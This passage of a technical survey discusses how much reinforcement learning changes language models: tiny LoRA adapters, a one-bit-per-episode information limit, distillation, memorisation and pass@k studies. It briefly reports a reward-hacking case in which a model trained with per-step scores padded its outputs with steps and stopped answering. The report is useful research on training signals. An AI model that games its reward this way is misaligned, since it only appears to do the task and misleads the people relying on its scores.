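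SFT reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. According to Morris and colleagues, this is because a worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter. An SFT model therefore has to learn the wording along with the method. RL consistently reinforces only the features that affect the reward.

The SFT model learned from solutions supplied with the dataset, while the RL model learned from its own answers, so the comparison varies the source of the answers as well as the use of reward. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT might behave differently on the model's own outputs. Until somebody tests that with a 13-parameter adapter, either or both could explain the gap.

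### How much of the gain is answer format?

The same paper also reports a GSM8K score of 88.2% for the same untrained model in a different setup, using figures from earlier work by Zeng and colleagues. The weights are identical, so the 12-point difference from 76% must come from how the model was evaluated, whether through the prompt, the sampling method, or the rules for extracting the final answer. Training a 13-parameter adapter on harder problems raised the score from 88.2% to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points, compared with 15 from the 76% baseline.

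Much of the 15-point gain may therefore have come from learning the answer format that the first setup required. We can't tell exactly how much, because the adapters in the two setups were also trained on different data. Testing the untrained model with several prompts and a more lenient answer checker would help separate better formatting from better reasoning.

Format is a less convincing explanation for the larger gains on harder tests. With the same 13 parameters, accuracy rose from 64.6% to 74.6% on a set of 500 MATH problems and from 30.0% to 54.5% on AMC 2023, a school competition. The untrained scores again come from Zeng and colleagues, so differences in evaluation could still account for part of these gains. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer solutions.

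Other models needed more parameters to come close to full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues averaged six mathematics tests, and the table shows how much of full fine-tuning's gain each adapter achieved:

| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 16 matrices | 29% | 66% | not reported |
| One per matrix | 80% | 87% | 29% |
| Two per matrix | 88% | 95% | 70% |
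| 512 per matrix | 93% | 96% | 80% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved the most with full fine-tuning, from an average of 37.2% to 59.5%. Small adapters also fell furthest short of full fine-tuning on this model. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 20.0% with one parameter per matrix, 30.0% with 512 and 40.0% with full fine-tuning. That test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, but the six-test average shows the same order.

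On GSM8K, Llama models needed roughly ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues say Qwen may have already seen similar problems in its original training. If so, small adapters were enough for Qwen partly because that training had prepared it for the test. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer parameters to reach 95% of their best performance.

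### Copying an RL model into an adapter

Another way to measure how much RL changes a model is to let RL adjust every weight and then see how small an adapter can reproduce the result. Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* with four pairs of models, each pairing a Qwen model of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with a version of it trained with RL on mathematics.

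The researchers gave the original model a rank-32 adapter on its attention matrices. In a method they call KL-LoRA, they trained the adapter to match the RL model's token probabilities on that model's solutions to 100 randomly chosen problems, by minimising KL(RL model‖adapted model). In all four pairs, the adapted model matched the RL model's accuracy on GSM8K and the 500 MATH problems. The adapters had 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the models, or about 20 million for a 7-billion-parameter model.

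This is good evidence that a modest adapter can hold the improvement RL made on these two tests. Akgül and colleagues also claim that the adapter captures the entire change in the model's distribution. Equal accuracy can't establish that, because two models can solve the same share of problems and still differ in wording, range of solutions or behaviour on other tasks.

KL-LoRA also complicates the contrast between RL and SFT. Its adapter received no reward and learned from another model's outputs, yet 100 problems were enough. Supervised training can evidently fit a useful change into a small adapter when the targets come from a model close to the one being trained. The worked solutions that Morris and colleagues used for SFT may have been much further from Qwen's own style, though their adapters were also far smaller.

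Akgül and colleagues think the change is easy to store because RL alters few of the model's token choices. At each point in a text written by the original model, they compared that model's most likely next token with the RL model's. The two differed at only 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the original model was uncertain. The RL model's choice fell outside the original's top five at only 0.01% to 0.12% of positions.

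The researchers also replaced the original model's token with the RL model's wherever the two disagreed. This reproduced the RL model's accuracy exactly, which they present as evidence that those few tokens cause the whole improvement. But both models always chose their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement makes the original model write the RL model's answer. Their control is more informative. Inserting random plausible tokens instead left accuracy no better than before, so just disturbing the original model's choices wasn't enough to improve it.

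### When adapters fail

If a small adapter is enough, a larger one should be at least as good, since it can represent everything the smaller one can. In practice, it can be much worse. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on about 5,400 of DeepMath's hardest problems, using the same learning rate for every rank:

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
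|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Full fine-tuning scored 77.3%, so rank 1 was again sufficient. The collapse at high rank must be a failure of optimisation, because those adapters had more capacity than the ones that worked. Kazakov and Javat note that Thinking Machines saw no such collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Thinking Machines tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, and Kazakov and Javat accept that tuning could change where the collapse occurs.

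The rank-64 adapter fell from 73.1% to 8.7% when the batch size doubled from 64 to 128, and a second run with a different random seed gave almost the same result. The number of passes through the data was fixed, so doubling the batch size also halved the number of updates. Fewer updates can't be the whole explanation, because the rank-8 adapter still reached 64.0% with the same number of updates.

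Kazakov and Javat also measured the effective rank of each update, a measure that gives strong directions more weight than weak ones. An update with five equally strong directions has an effective rank of 5. The effective rank averaged 4.7 for the rank-8 adapter and only 18 for the rank-256 adapter, so raising the nominal rank 32-fold made the update less than four times as broad. But the rank-256 update was still broader than the working rank-64 adapter's update, so a narrow update doesn't explain the collapse either.

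One result suggests that small adapters may be less adequate outside mathematics. On Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, a rank-8 adapter scored 11.8% after RL and full fine-tuning scored 19.1%. But QuanTA, an adapter that builds a higher-rank update out of small blocks of numbers, scored 20.6% with less than 0.6% as many trainable parameters as the full model. The rank-8 adapter's form or training may therefore have mattered more than its size. The researchers ran each method only once on the puzzles, and full fine-tuning's scores on the mathematics problems varied by several points between seeds.

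Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) found a different pattern in small models. In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, they trained five models of at most 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO, each for no more than 24 hours on a single GPU. Rank-8 adapters made little progress, but rank-256 adapters clearly improved some models. One of these was DeepScaleR-1.5B, which had already been through a long RL run and whose score on the 2024 AIME rose from 28.9% to 40.0%.

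At the same rank, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B became much worse at MATH problems, and Qwen3-0.6B nearly collapsed. Khan and colleagues suggest that noisy updates damaged models that were already close to their best. They had too little memory for full fine-tuning, so they couldn't check whether it would have avoided the problem. The rank-8 adapters may also have needed a higher learning rate or more than the few hundred updates that fit into a day.

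Low-rank RL can work well in models of this size. Khan and colleagues cite Tina, a 2025 series of models made by using RL to train LoRA adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored over 43% on the 2024 AIME. So the failures in their own experiments don't show that small models always need large adapters.

### What counts as enough

How large an adapter needs to be depends on how much of the possible gain a developer wants. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training 13 parameters is enough to match full fine-tuning on GSM8K, where both score about 92% and there is little room to improve. It isn't enough to match full fine-tuning's average across six tests of varying difficulty, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, even 100,000 parameters missed a fifth of the possible gain. Rank-1 LoRA, which has millions of parameters, has a much stronger record, but almost all of it is in mathematics.

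The answer also depends on the base model. Kazakov and Javat trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B on the same hard DeepMath problems that Qwen learned from, and neither model got above 4% with any adapter. They didn't try full fine-tuning on these two models, but the models probably failed to learn because they rarely produced a correct answer for RL to reward, and training more parameters wouldn't fix that.

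The smallest adapters also limit what RL can have added. Thirteen bfloat16 numbers occupy 26 bytes, or 208 bits. An adapter of that size can select one of many behaviours that the frozen weights make possible, but it is too small to hold a body of new mathematical knowledge. Almost everything the model used to solve the additional problems was therefore already in the frozen weights.

That conclusion applies to the 13-parameter runs and doesn't necessarily extend to RL that trains every weight. If a small adapter matches full fine-tuning on a mathematics test, then the gain on that test didn't require a larger change, but full fine-tuning may have changed other things that the test didn't measure. These experiments also don't cover tasks that require a model to learn many new facts, or long assignments in which it acts over hundreds of steps.

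## How much information does one episode carry?

Morris and colleagues scored tens of thousands of answers to train a 13-parameter adapter that can hold only 208 bits. Thinking Machines had earlier argued that RL needs little capacity, because each episode gives a policy gradient at most about one bit of information about the reward. The argument is a short proof that holds under its assumptions, but it gives only an upper limit and covers only information about the reward.

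### Deriving the limit

Suppose an observer knows everything about a training run except the reward function, R. The observer has the current weights and a record of every earlier episode, and now sees the next update, G. The aim is to put an upper bound on how much the observer can learn about R from G, beyond what the history already revealed. Mutual information, written I( ; ), measures how much one quantity reveals about another on average.

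For a single episode, the REINFORCE update is

G = A · S, where S = ∇log π(y | x)

S is the direction in which the weights must move to make the output y more likely. It has one entry for every weight, whereas the advantage A is a single number. Statisticians call S the score vector, although it has nothing to do with the reward. Thinking Machines' proof has four steps, all of which take the history as known:

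1. The update is calculated from S and A, so it can't reveal more about R than S and A reveal together: I(G; R) ≤ I(S, A; R). This is the data processing inequality.
2. What S and A reveal together is what S reveals alone, plus what A adds once S is known: I(S, A; R) = I(S; R) + I(A; R | S).
3. S reveals nothing new. The model writes y before the scorer sees it, and S depends only on the prompt, y and the current weights. Earlier rewards shaped those weights, but the observer already knows about them. So I(S; R) = 0.
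4. A can't reveal more than the uncertainty about its own value, which is its entropy: I(A; R | S) ≤ H(A).

Together these give

I(G; R | history) ≤ H(A)

With a pass-or-fail reward and a fixed baseline, A has two possible values, so the limit is one bit. If A has B possible values, the limit is log₂ B bits. The limit does not depend on the size of the model or the length of the output. The limits for successive episodes add up, so a run of N pass-or-fail episodes supplies at most N bits.

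In GRPO, each advantage also depends on the other attempts in the group. With eight attempts and no division by the standard deviation, an advantage can take 15 different values, so its entropy can exceed one bit. But all eight advantages come from the same eight rewards, so the whole group still supplies at most eight bits. It supplies slightly less than that because GRPO makes the same zero update whether every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

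### Why the pass rate matters

An episode supplies a full bit only if the model has an even chance of success. The table compares a pass-or-fail reward with being shown the answer, for a question that has only one right answer:

| Pass rate | Most information from one reward | Information from seeing the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | 6.6 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 10.0 bits |

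At a pass rate of 0.1%, a success carries about 10 bits but comes only once in a thousand attempts, while each failure carries about 0.0014 bits. On average, the model needs at least 88 episodes to gain one bit. If GRPO samples a group of eight attempts per question, more than 99% of groups would contain no success and so produce no update.

At a pass rate of zero, the reward carries no information. An observer who didn't know the pass rate could still learn something from a long run of failures, but GRPO couldn't use that information.

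Suppose a player must identify one of 1,024 numbers, which takes 10 bits of information. Seeing the answer once is enough. A player told only "higher" or "lower" can halve the possibilities each time and needs about 10 guesses, while one told only "right" or "wrong" needs about 512 on average. Both kinds of feedback are binary, but most of the "wrong" replies are nearly certain in advance, so they carry little information. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 small training runs on a similar memorisation task. As the number of candidates grew, supervised learning needed roughly the same number of examples, while RL needed proportionally more episodes.

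### How much information did actual runs supply?

Thinking Machines used the limit to predict how large an adapter needs to be for RL. Its run on MATH covered about 10,000 problems with 32 samples each, so the rewards supplied at most 320,000 bits. Earlier experiments with synthetic data suggest that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. A rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, so by that estimate it could store 6 million bits, almost 19 times the most the rewards could supply.

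The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run was much longer, at 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 samples per question. That makes 5.3 million episodes, which carry at most 5.3 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, an adapter with 2.7 million parameters could hold them, and Thinking Machines predicts that low-rank RL could reproduce the result.

The limit can be very loose, however. In the GSM8K run by Morris and colleagues, three passes over 7,500 problems with four samples each made 90,000 episodes, which could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. But the adapter's 13 trained parameters can hold only 208 bits, less than a quarter of one percent of that maximum. An adapter with a single parameter, which can hold only 16 bits, still gained about 4 points.

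The gap exists partly because most of the information in a reward concerns a particular problem. A reward for answering 42 is evidence about whether 42 is the answer to that problem, which doesn't help with the next one. A general lesson, such as writing out each step, can contain far less information, and thousands of rewards may repeat it.

Akgül and colleagues also found that a small amount of reward information can be enough to match full RL. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, samples a few hundred answers from the base model to a few dozen mathematics problems that the model solves only some of the time. It then trains the model to make the tokens that led to correct answers more likely, but only at points where the base model was uncertain which token to write. Elsewhere, it keeps the model's probabilities close to their original values. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the resulting models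 matched or beat models trained with full RL.

A few hundred pass-or-fail labels contain at most a few hundred bits. The base model's uncertainty showed where to make changes, so the labels only had to show which choices were better. The true total is somewhat higher because the researchers also scored attempts when looking for suitable problems.

### What the limit leaves out

An update contains much more than information about the reward, because the score vector depends on every token of the output. If a correct answer contains an odd turn of phrase, the update makes that phrase more likely too. The phrase came from the model and random sampling, so it carries no information about the reward, but reinforcing it can still change how the model behaves. The limit on information about the reward also doesn't limit the size of the update, since the same bit can produce a small or large step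 depending on the learning rate.

The proof also assumes that the model gets no new information about what earns the reward while writing its output. This is reasonable for a mathematics problem that the model solves alone, but it can fail for an agent that uses tools. Suppose a coding agent runs a test, the error message shows the expected result, and the agent writes that result into its program. The score vector itself then depends on what earns the reward, so the term that was zero in step 3 is positive, and one successful episode can put more than one bit of information about the task into the weights. Similarly, an agent might read a date on a web page and repeat it in a rewarded answer, and H(A) does not limit how much of that information the update can carry.

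A more detailed reward raises the limit. In *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?*, Lu (2025) attributes the bottleneck to giving the whole episode a single advantage. Giving each step its own advantage can remove it, but adding parameters or computing power can't. Thinking Machines says the limit may apply only to policy gradients. In model-based RL, a model learns to predict what it will observe, so it could learn a lot even from an episode that earns no reward.

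### Dense feedback

Language models typically have a loss of about 1 bit per token, as Thinking Machines notes, so SFT on a 1,000-token solution can supply around 1,000 bits. The total loss during the first pass through a dataset is an upper limit on the information needed to memorise it. Memorising the exact wording usually takes far more information than learning to do the task.

Suppose half of a model's solutions begin with "First" and half with "Let's", and the choice doesn't affect the result. If every SFT target begins with "First", the first token of each target initially carries one irrelevant bit of information. In RL, solutions with either opening succeed equally often, so the pushes towards each one cancel out over many samples, though random differences between batches can still cause some drift. Morris and colleagues base their explanation of why RL works with tiny adapters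 on this cancelling.

The amount of new information also depends on where the text comes from. 1–0 Reinforce, which trains a model on its own correct answers, raises the probability of every token in them, just as SFT does. But the model wrote those tokens, and it learns only which answers passed from the reward, so the one-bit limit still applies.

On-policy distillation adds outside information at every token, because a teacher grades each token the student writes. To compare it with RL, Thinking Machines used RL to train Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath with a rank-128 adapter, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The student, with an adapter of the same rank, matched the teacher's score on AIME problems in fewer than 10 updates, whereas RL had taken 70. Distillation also worked with shorter outputs and smaller batches, which helped it use 50 to 100 times less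 computation overall.

The student had a finished policy to copy, whereas RL first had to find one. Thinking Machines suggests that this search takes most of RL's computation. The company also tried distillation with a single calculus problem. After 20 updates on 5,120 attempts at that problem, the student approximately matched its teacher on AIME. One problem can't contain much mathematics, so the student probably learned a way of working that relied on knowledge it already had.

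If an answer has thousands of tokens, distillation gives thousands of times as many scores as RL, but here it reduced the number of updates only seven- to tenfold. Much of the extra feedback may have been redundant, or the size of each update may have limited how fast the student could learn.

The teacher's feedback may also measure something other than success. In *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026) combined a correctness reward with grades from a teacher that had access to the correct answer. At about 40% of tokens, the two pushed the weights in conflicting directions. The teacher may still have been right at those tokens, because the reward also reinforces the bad steps in a successful answer.

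*Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) finds a lot of noise in teachers' grades and concludes that distillation works mainly by suppressing tokens to which the student already gave low probability. A method based on that idea also substantially improved reasoning without a teacher. If that explanation is right, students may use only a small part of the information their teachers supply.

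### Information per unit of computation

Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that RL is a very inefficient way to get information into a model. During pretraining, the original training on a large body of text, each token could in principle supply about 16 bits, because there are around 100,000 possible tokens. Ord estimates that it supplies closer to 3 bits for most of pretraining, once the model can use the context to predict the next token. An RL episode supplies at most one bit in total. That is 0.0001 bits per token for an episode of 10,000 tokens, and 0.000001 for one of a million tokens, a plausible length for an agent working on a long task. On these figures, pretraining supplies between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information for a similar amount of computation.

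Ord checks the 3-bit estimate against GPT-4, assuming a trillion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens. This gives about 3 bits of storage per token only if each parameter is counted at its full size of roughly 30 bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Thinking Machines cites, GPT-4 could retain only 0.2 bits per token, which is still far more than a long RL episode can supply per token.

RL is even less efficient when the pass rate is low. An untrained model choosing among 100,000 tokens would guess the right one about once in 100,000 tries, so a pass-or-fail reward would supply about 0.0002 bits per try, compared with 16.6 bits from seeing the right token. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes a similar amount of computation, a model trained from scratch with RL would spend most of the run learning almost nothing. This is a good reason to apply RL after pretraining, and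 to choose questions that the model gets right about half the time. In games, self-play keeps the win rate near 50% because the opponent is equally strong. Rewards also carry little information once a model is reliable, since a reward at a pass rate of 99% carries no more information than one at 1%.

Ord points out that these comparisons ignore differences in how valuable each bit is, since the exact wording of a hasty online comment is of little use, while success at a task nearly always matters to that task. Pretraining supplies a huge amount of information about text in general, but only some of it concerns how to solve a particular kind of problem, which is what a reward measures directly. If a capable model needs only a small adjustment, a few relevant bits could improve it faster than many bits that are mostly about something else. Learning a language from pass-or-fail rewards would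 take far more information, and RL would be impractically slow.

This explains RL's rapid gains well, but it can understate the noise in the training signal. Even if the reward is entirely relevant, each update also reinforces tokens that made no difference, and averaging out that noise takes many samples. The reward's relevance also depends on the scorer, since one that checks only the final answer can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach it.

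Ord suspects that scarce information limits the breadth of what RL teaches more than its depth. A model trained on a narrow task can become extremely good at it, but Ord expects RL to bring fewer unplanned improvements on other tasks than pretraining did. In DeepMind's early work on Atari, training an agent on one game usually made it harder for the agent to learn another. The bit count alone doesn't establish that RL teaches less broadly, because a lesson that takes few bits to describe can still apply to many tasks.

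### Do small adapters work because rewards carry little information?

If small adapters work because rewards carry so little information, denser feedback should require larger ones. Gernitis (2026), in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a student project at Stanford, tested this on MATH with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The same GRPO algorithm used either one score for the whole answer, one for each reasoning step, or one from a teacher for each token. The untrained model solved 37.5% of the test problems. These are averages over three runs:

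| Feedback | Rank 1 | Rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 55.0% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| One score per step (highest point) | 46.7% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| One score per token | 42.7% | 43.0% | 42.0% |

Rank 1 did about as well as full fine-tuning with each kind of feedback, but the experiment was too small to support Gernitis's conclusion that the information explanation is false. Each run trained on only 1,600 answers of at most 1,536 tokens, or at most 2.5 million token scores. A rank-1 adapter for this model has roughly a million parameters, enough to store about 2 million bits, so even the densest feedback could barely have filled it. The test set also had only 100 problems, which makes differences of a few points hard to detect.

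The runs with a score per step later collapsed to almost zero accuracy. The scorer rated how plausible each step looked without access to the right answer, and the model could get more reward by writing more steps. Eventually it filled the available space with steps and never gave an answer. The extra scores gave the model more information about what the scorer rated highly, which was a poor guide to correctness.

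Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates*, looked at how much dense feedback changes the weights. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and two versions of it that had gone through RL, DeepScaleR and JustRL. They compared each RL version with copies of the original model that had learned from it through on-policy distillation or SFT. In this table, the first percentage is the size of the change relative to the original weights, and the second is the share of weights that moved by no more than 0.00001:

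| Training | DeepScaleR | JustRL |
|---|---|---|
| RL | 0.07% / 78% | 0.50% / 35% |
| On-policy distillation from the RL version | 0.05% / 83% | 0.12% / 70% |
| SFT from the RL version | 0.83% / 27% | 0.72% / 29% |

Distillation gave feedback on every token, yet it changed the weights less than RL did in both cases. So a small change doesn't require scarce feedback, and JustRL shows that scarce feedback doesn't always produce one. The small changes more likely come from training on the model's own outputs, although different learning rates could explain part of the gap between distillation and SFT.

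Yu and colleagues then kept only the strongest 1% of directions in each matrix's update and scaled the result up to the full update's size. With distillation from DeepScaleR, the reduced update scored 41.5% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 39.4% for the full update and 29.2% for the original model. The improvement from dense feedback evidently fits into relatively few directions. With SFT, the same procedure lowered the score from 38.3% to 1.7%. But SFT's update was much larger and less concentrated, so scaling up its strongest directions may have caused the drop.

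Small adapters can therefore succeed even when feedback is plentiful, probably because the model they need to reach is close to the base model. Akgül and colleagues' rank-32 adapter is another example, since it learned from the teacher's scores for several of the most likely tokens at every position. In these mathematics experiments, the adapters seem to have had little to store, however much feedback the model received. Capacity does matter when there is a lot to store. Thinking Machines found that its low-rank adapters fell behind in SFT on large datasets.

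## What has reward been shown to store, and what does it fail to store?

An episode can reveal at most one bit about the reward, but a trained model may keep far less than that. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured how much information about individual training examples an adapter stores after RL and after SFT. The results concern facts and answers. Whether reward can also teach new skills is disputed separately, and most of the evidence comes from comparing which problems a model can solve before and after RL.

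### Counting memorised bits

Any language model can be used to compress text. A text to which the model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to encode, so likelier texts take less space. Tan and colleagues trained adapters on sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries 11 bits and each sequence 704, and there is no pattern to learn. If the trained model can encode one of these sequences in 500 bits, it must have memorised 204 bits of it. In general,

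memorised bits of x = max(0, log₂(1/Q(x)) − log₂(1/p(x)))

where Q(x) is the probability of drawing x at random and p(x) is the probability that the trained model gives it. The researchers trained each adapter on datasets of different sizes and took the largest total as its capacity.

On a model with 2.2 million parameters, LoRA adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter, compared with 3.95 for full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on two small Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter, and those figures were still rising when training stopped. Thinking Machines' assumption of 2 bits per parameter was therefore reasonable. Adapters on the feed-forward matrices stored about 1.5 times as much as same-sized adapters on the attention matrices, and more than four times as much on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

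The frozen model's knowledge made little difference to this capacity. Adapters on a randomly initialised network stored slightly more than adapters on a trained one, once the researchers added one trainable number to rescale the network's outputs.

### Secrets that the model had to guess

The researchers then trained a rank-4 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with either SFT or GRPO, making three passes over 2,000 prompts. Most prompts contained an invented personnel record and asked for one item from it, so the model only had to copy the answer. Some prompts instead asked for a planted secret, such as a particular user's code, that was not in the prompt. SFT used the secret as a target, whereas under GRPO the model had to guess it and received a reward of 1 if it was right.

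SFT and GRPO both reached 100% accuracy on new copying questions. SFT also stored 92% of the bits in two-digit secrets and 60% of the bits in eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none. SFT stored 4.5 of the 26.4 bits in an eight-digit secret when the secret appeared once in the training set, and 23.8 when it appeared 16 times.

GRPO failed because the model rarely or never guessed the secrets. Before training, it gave the right two-digit code a probability of roughly 1 in 550. For each code that appeared 64 times in the training set, GRPO sampled 1,536 answers, and at most ten were right. Encoding such a code took 9.1 bits on average before training and 8.9 afterwards. That is still more than the 6.6 bits needed if all two-digit codes are equally likely, so by this measure the model stored nothing. The largest drop was 0.48 bits, for the code that the model guessed ten times. The model never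 guessed an eight-digit secret.

The adapter had plenty of capacity, since its 2.2 million parameters can hold over 4 million bits at the measured rates. The one-bit limit doesn't fully explain the failure either, because an observer could identify the code from a single rewarded guess. GRPO made only a small update after each rewarded guess, with a learning rate a tenth of SFT's and a penalty for moving away from the base model. Larger updates might have stored some of the two-digit codes, but not the eight-digit ones, for which the model never produced a correct answer to reinforce.

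### Answers the model already gives

GRPO stored some information about its training examples when the model could already produce the answers. The base model solved 77% of a set of three-digit additions. It solved 94.0% after GRPO and between 93.5% and 96.0% after SFT.

A model that has become better at addition encodes correct answers in fewer bits, whether or not it has seen them. Tan and colleagues therefore measured how much more the encoding had improved for the 2,000 training answers than for 2,000 unseen ones. They then subtracted the same difference for control adapters trained on other additions, which left about 193 bits for SFT and 57 for GRPO. The ratio of roughly three to one is uncertain, because the standard deviation was 36 bits for the SFT controls and 15 for the GRPO controls. Both totals are small, at no more than a tenth of a bit per example.

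GRPO can store an answer this way because a rewarded sample contains the whole answer. If the model writes 847 and earns a reward, the update makes every digit of 847 more likely for that question. The digits come from the model's own sample, and the reward adds at most one bit of information. RL can strengthen a model's memory of things it already says often, but it is a very poor way to teach a private fact that the model would almost never guess. The experiment covers only one small model and two artificial tasks, though the obstacle to learning an unguessable fact doesn't depend on model size.

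### New abilities or better odds?

A skill is harder to measure in bits, and most studies instead use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem with pass rate p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a pass rate of 5%, a model will probably fail on a single attempt but has a 99.9% chance of succeeding within 128. Raising that pass rate to 90% greatly improves pass@1 but hardly changes pass@128. To improve much at high k, the model must solve problems that it almost never solved before.

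Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem. In another RL run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, but fell with 256 attempts.

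A model with 128 attempts may find the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and for 23 of the RL model's 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where it is very hard to pass every test by guessing. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the RL model's solutions, but checked this on only two competition problems.

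*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a similar result for a short RL run. After RL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model had failed when it always chose its most likely token. When the researchers sampled the base model's answers instead, it solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would change the result. ProRL, another project from 2025, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and periodically reset the reference model used in its KL penalty. Its researchers argued that some problems came within the model's reach that the base model couldn't solve even with extensive sampling. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, a team that included four of ProRL's researchers, tested its models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. The table shows how many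 questions each model solved at least once:

| RL-trained model | Solved before and after RL | Solved only after RL | Solved only before RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

A question that a model solves once in several thousand attempts can move between these columns by chance. But if RL had changed nothing, gains and losses would be roughly equal, and losses were larger for every model tested.

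Some of ProRL's large gains came on problems that the base model could already solve occasionally. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, the share solved in one attempt rose from 12% to 96%, but both the base model and the ProRL model solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On three other types of puzzle, the first version of ProRL still solved more than the base model at the largest number of attempts tested. Long RL therefore seems to have made the model able to solve a few new problems, but unable to solve a larger number that it could solve before.

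SFT did better on this measure. Wu and colleagues compared SFT with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same base model and training problems. Within 256 attempts, the SFT model solved at least as many questions as the base model on all six tests, while the DAPO model solved fewer than the base model on four. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation from a stronger model raised pass@k at every k they compared. The teacher's solutions can contain ideas that the student would rarely produce on its own.

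*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why RL can reduce pass@k at high k even if it teaches something new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass rate is probably high enough that it would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already produces most often. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

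The average also hid some gains. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, although more problems stopped being solvable. Updating the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO gets no training signal when every attempt fails, but this experiment used a reward of −1 for wrong answers, so training could still make the failed attempts less likely. A fall in pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that RL taught the model nothing new.

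### A few changed choices

Token-level evidence also suggests that RL mostly selects among things the model can already do. Akgül and colleagues found that RL changed the most likely next token at 1% to 4% of positions, where the base model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. On average, the RL model's top token at these positions ranked close to second in the base model's predictions. They conclude that the base model can already produce the necessary reasoning paths and only needs to select the right one at a few points.

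But an answer made of familiar choices can still be extremely unlikely as a whole. Two percent of a 1,000-token solution is 20 tokens. If the base model gave each of the preferred tokens a probability of 0.3, it would make all 20 choices about once in 30 billion attempts. This isn't the model's pass rate, because other sequences of choices may also lead to the right answer. But we can't tell from the small number of changed tokens whether the base model could already solve the problem in practice.

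Wrong answers also helped the model learn which choices to make. Akgül and colleagues' ReasonMaxxer method raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on 500 MATH problems from 29.8% to 50.2%, but only to 39.8% when it used successful attempts alone. Penalising failures therefore accounted for about half of the gain, though the earlier experiments suggested that it may do little to prevent forgetting.

### How small gains compound

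*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how RL can produce what looks like a new ability by improving old ones. Suppose a problem has five steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It will solve the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model will solve the whole problem about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), or about seventy times as often.

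This also gives RL more successes to learn from. A GRPO group of eight attempts contains at least one success about 2% of the time at a pass rate of 0.24%, and about 77% of the time at 17%. A model can therefore improve on short problems until it sometimes solves longer ones, and then learn from those successes. An output that the base model would almost never have produced can become common after several such stages, even though RL only reinforces outputs that the current model samples.

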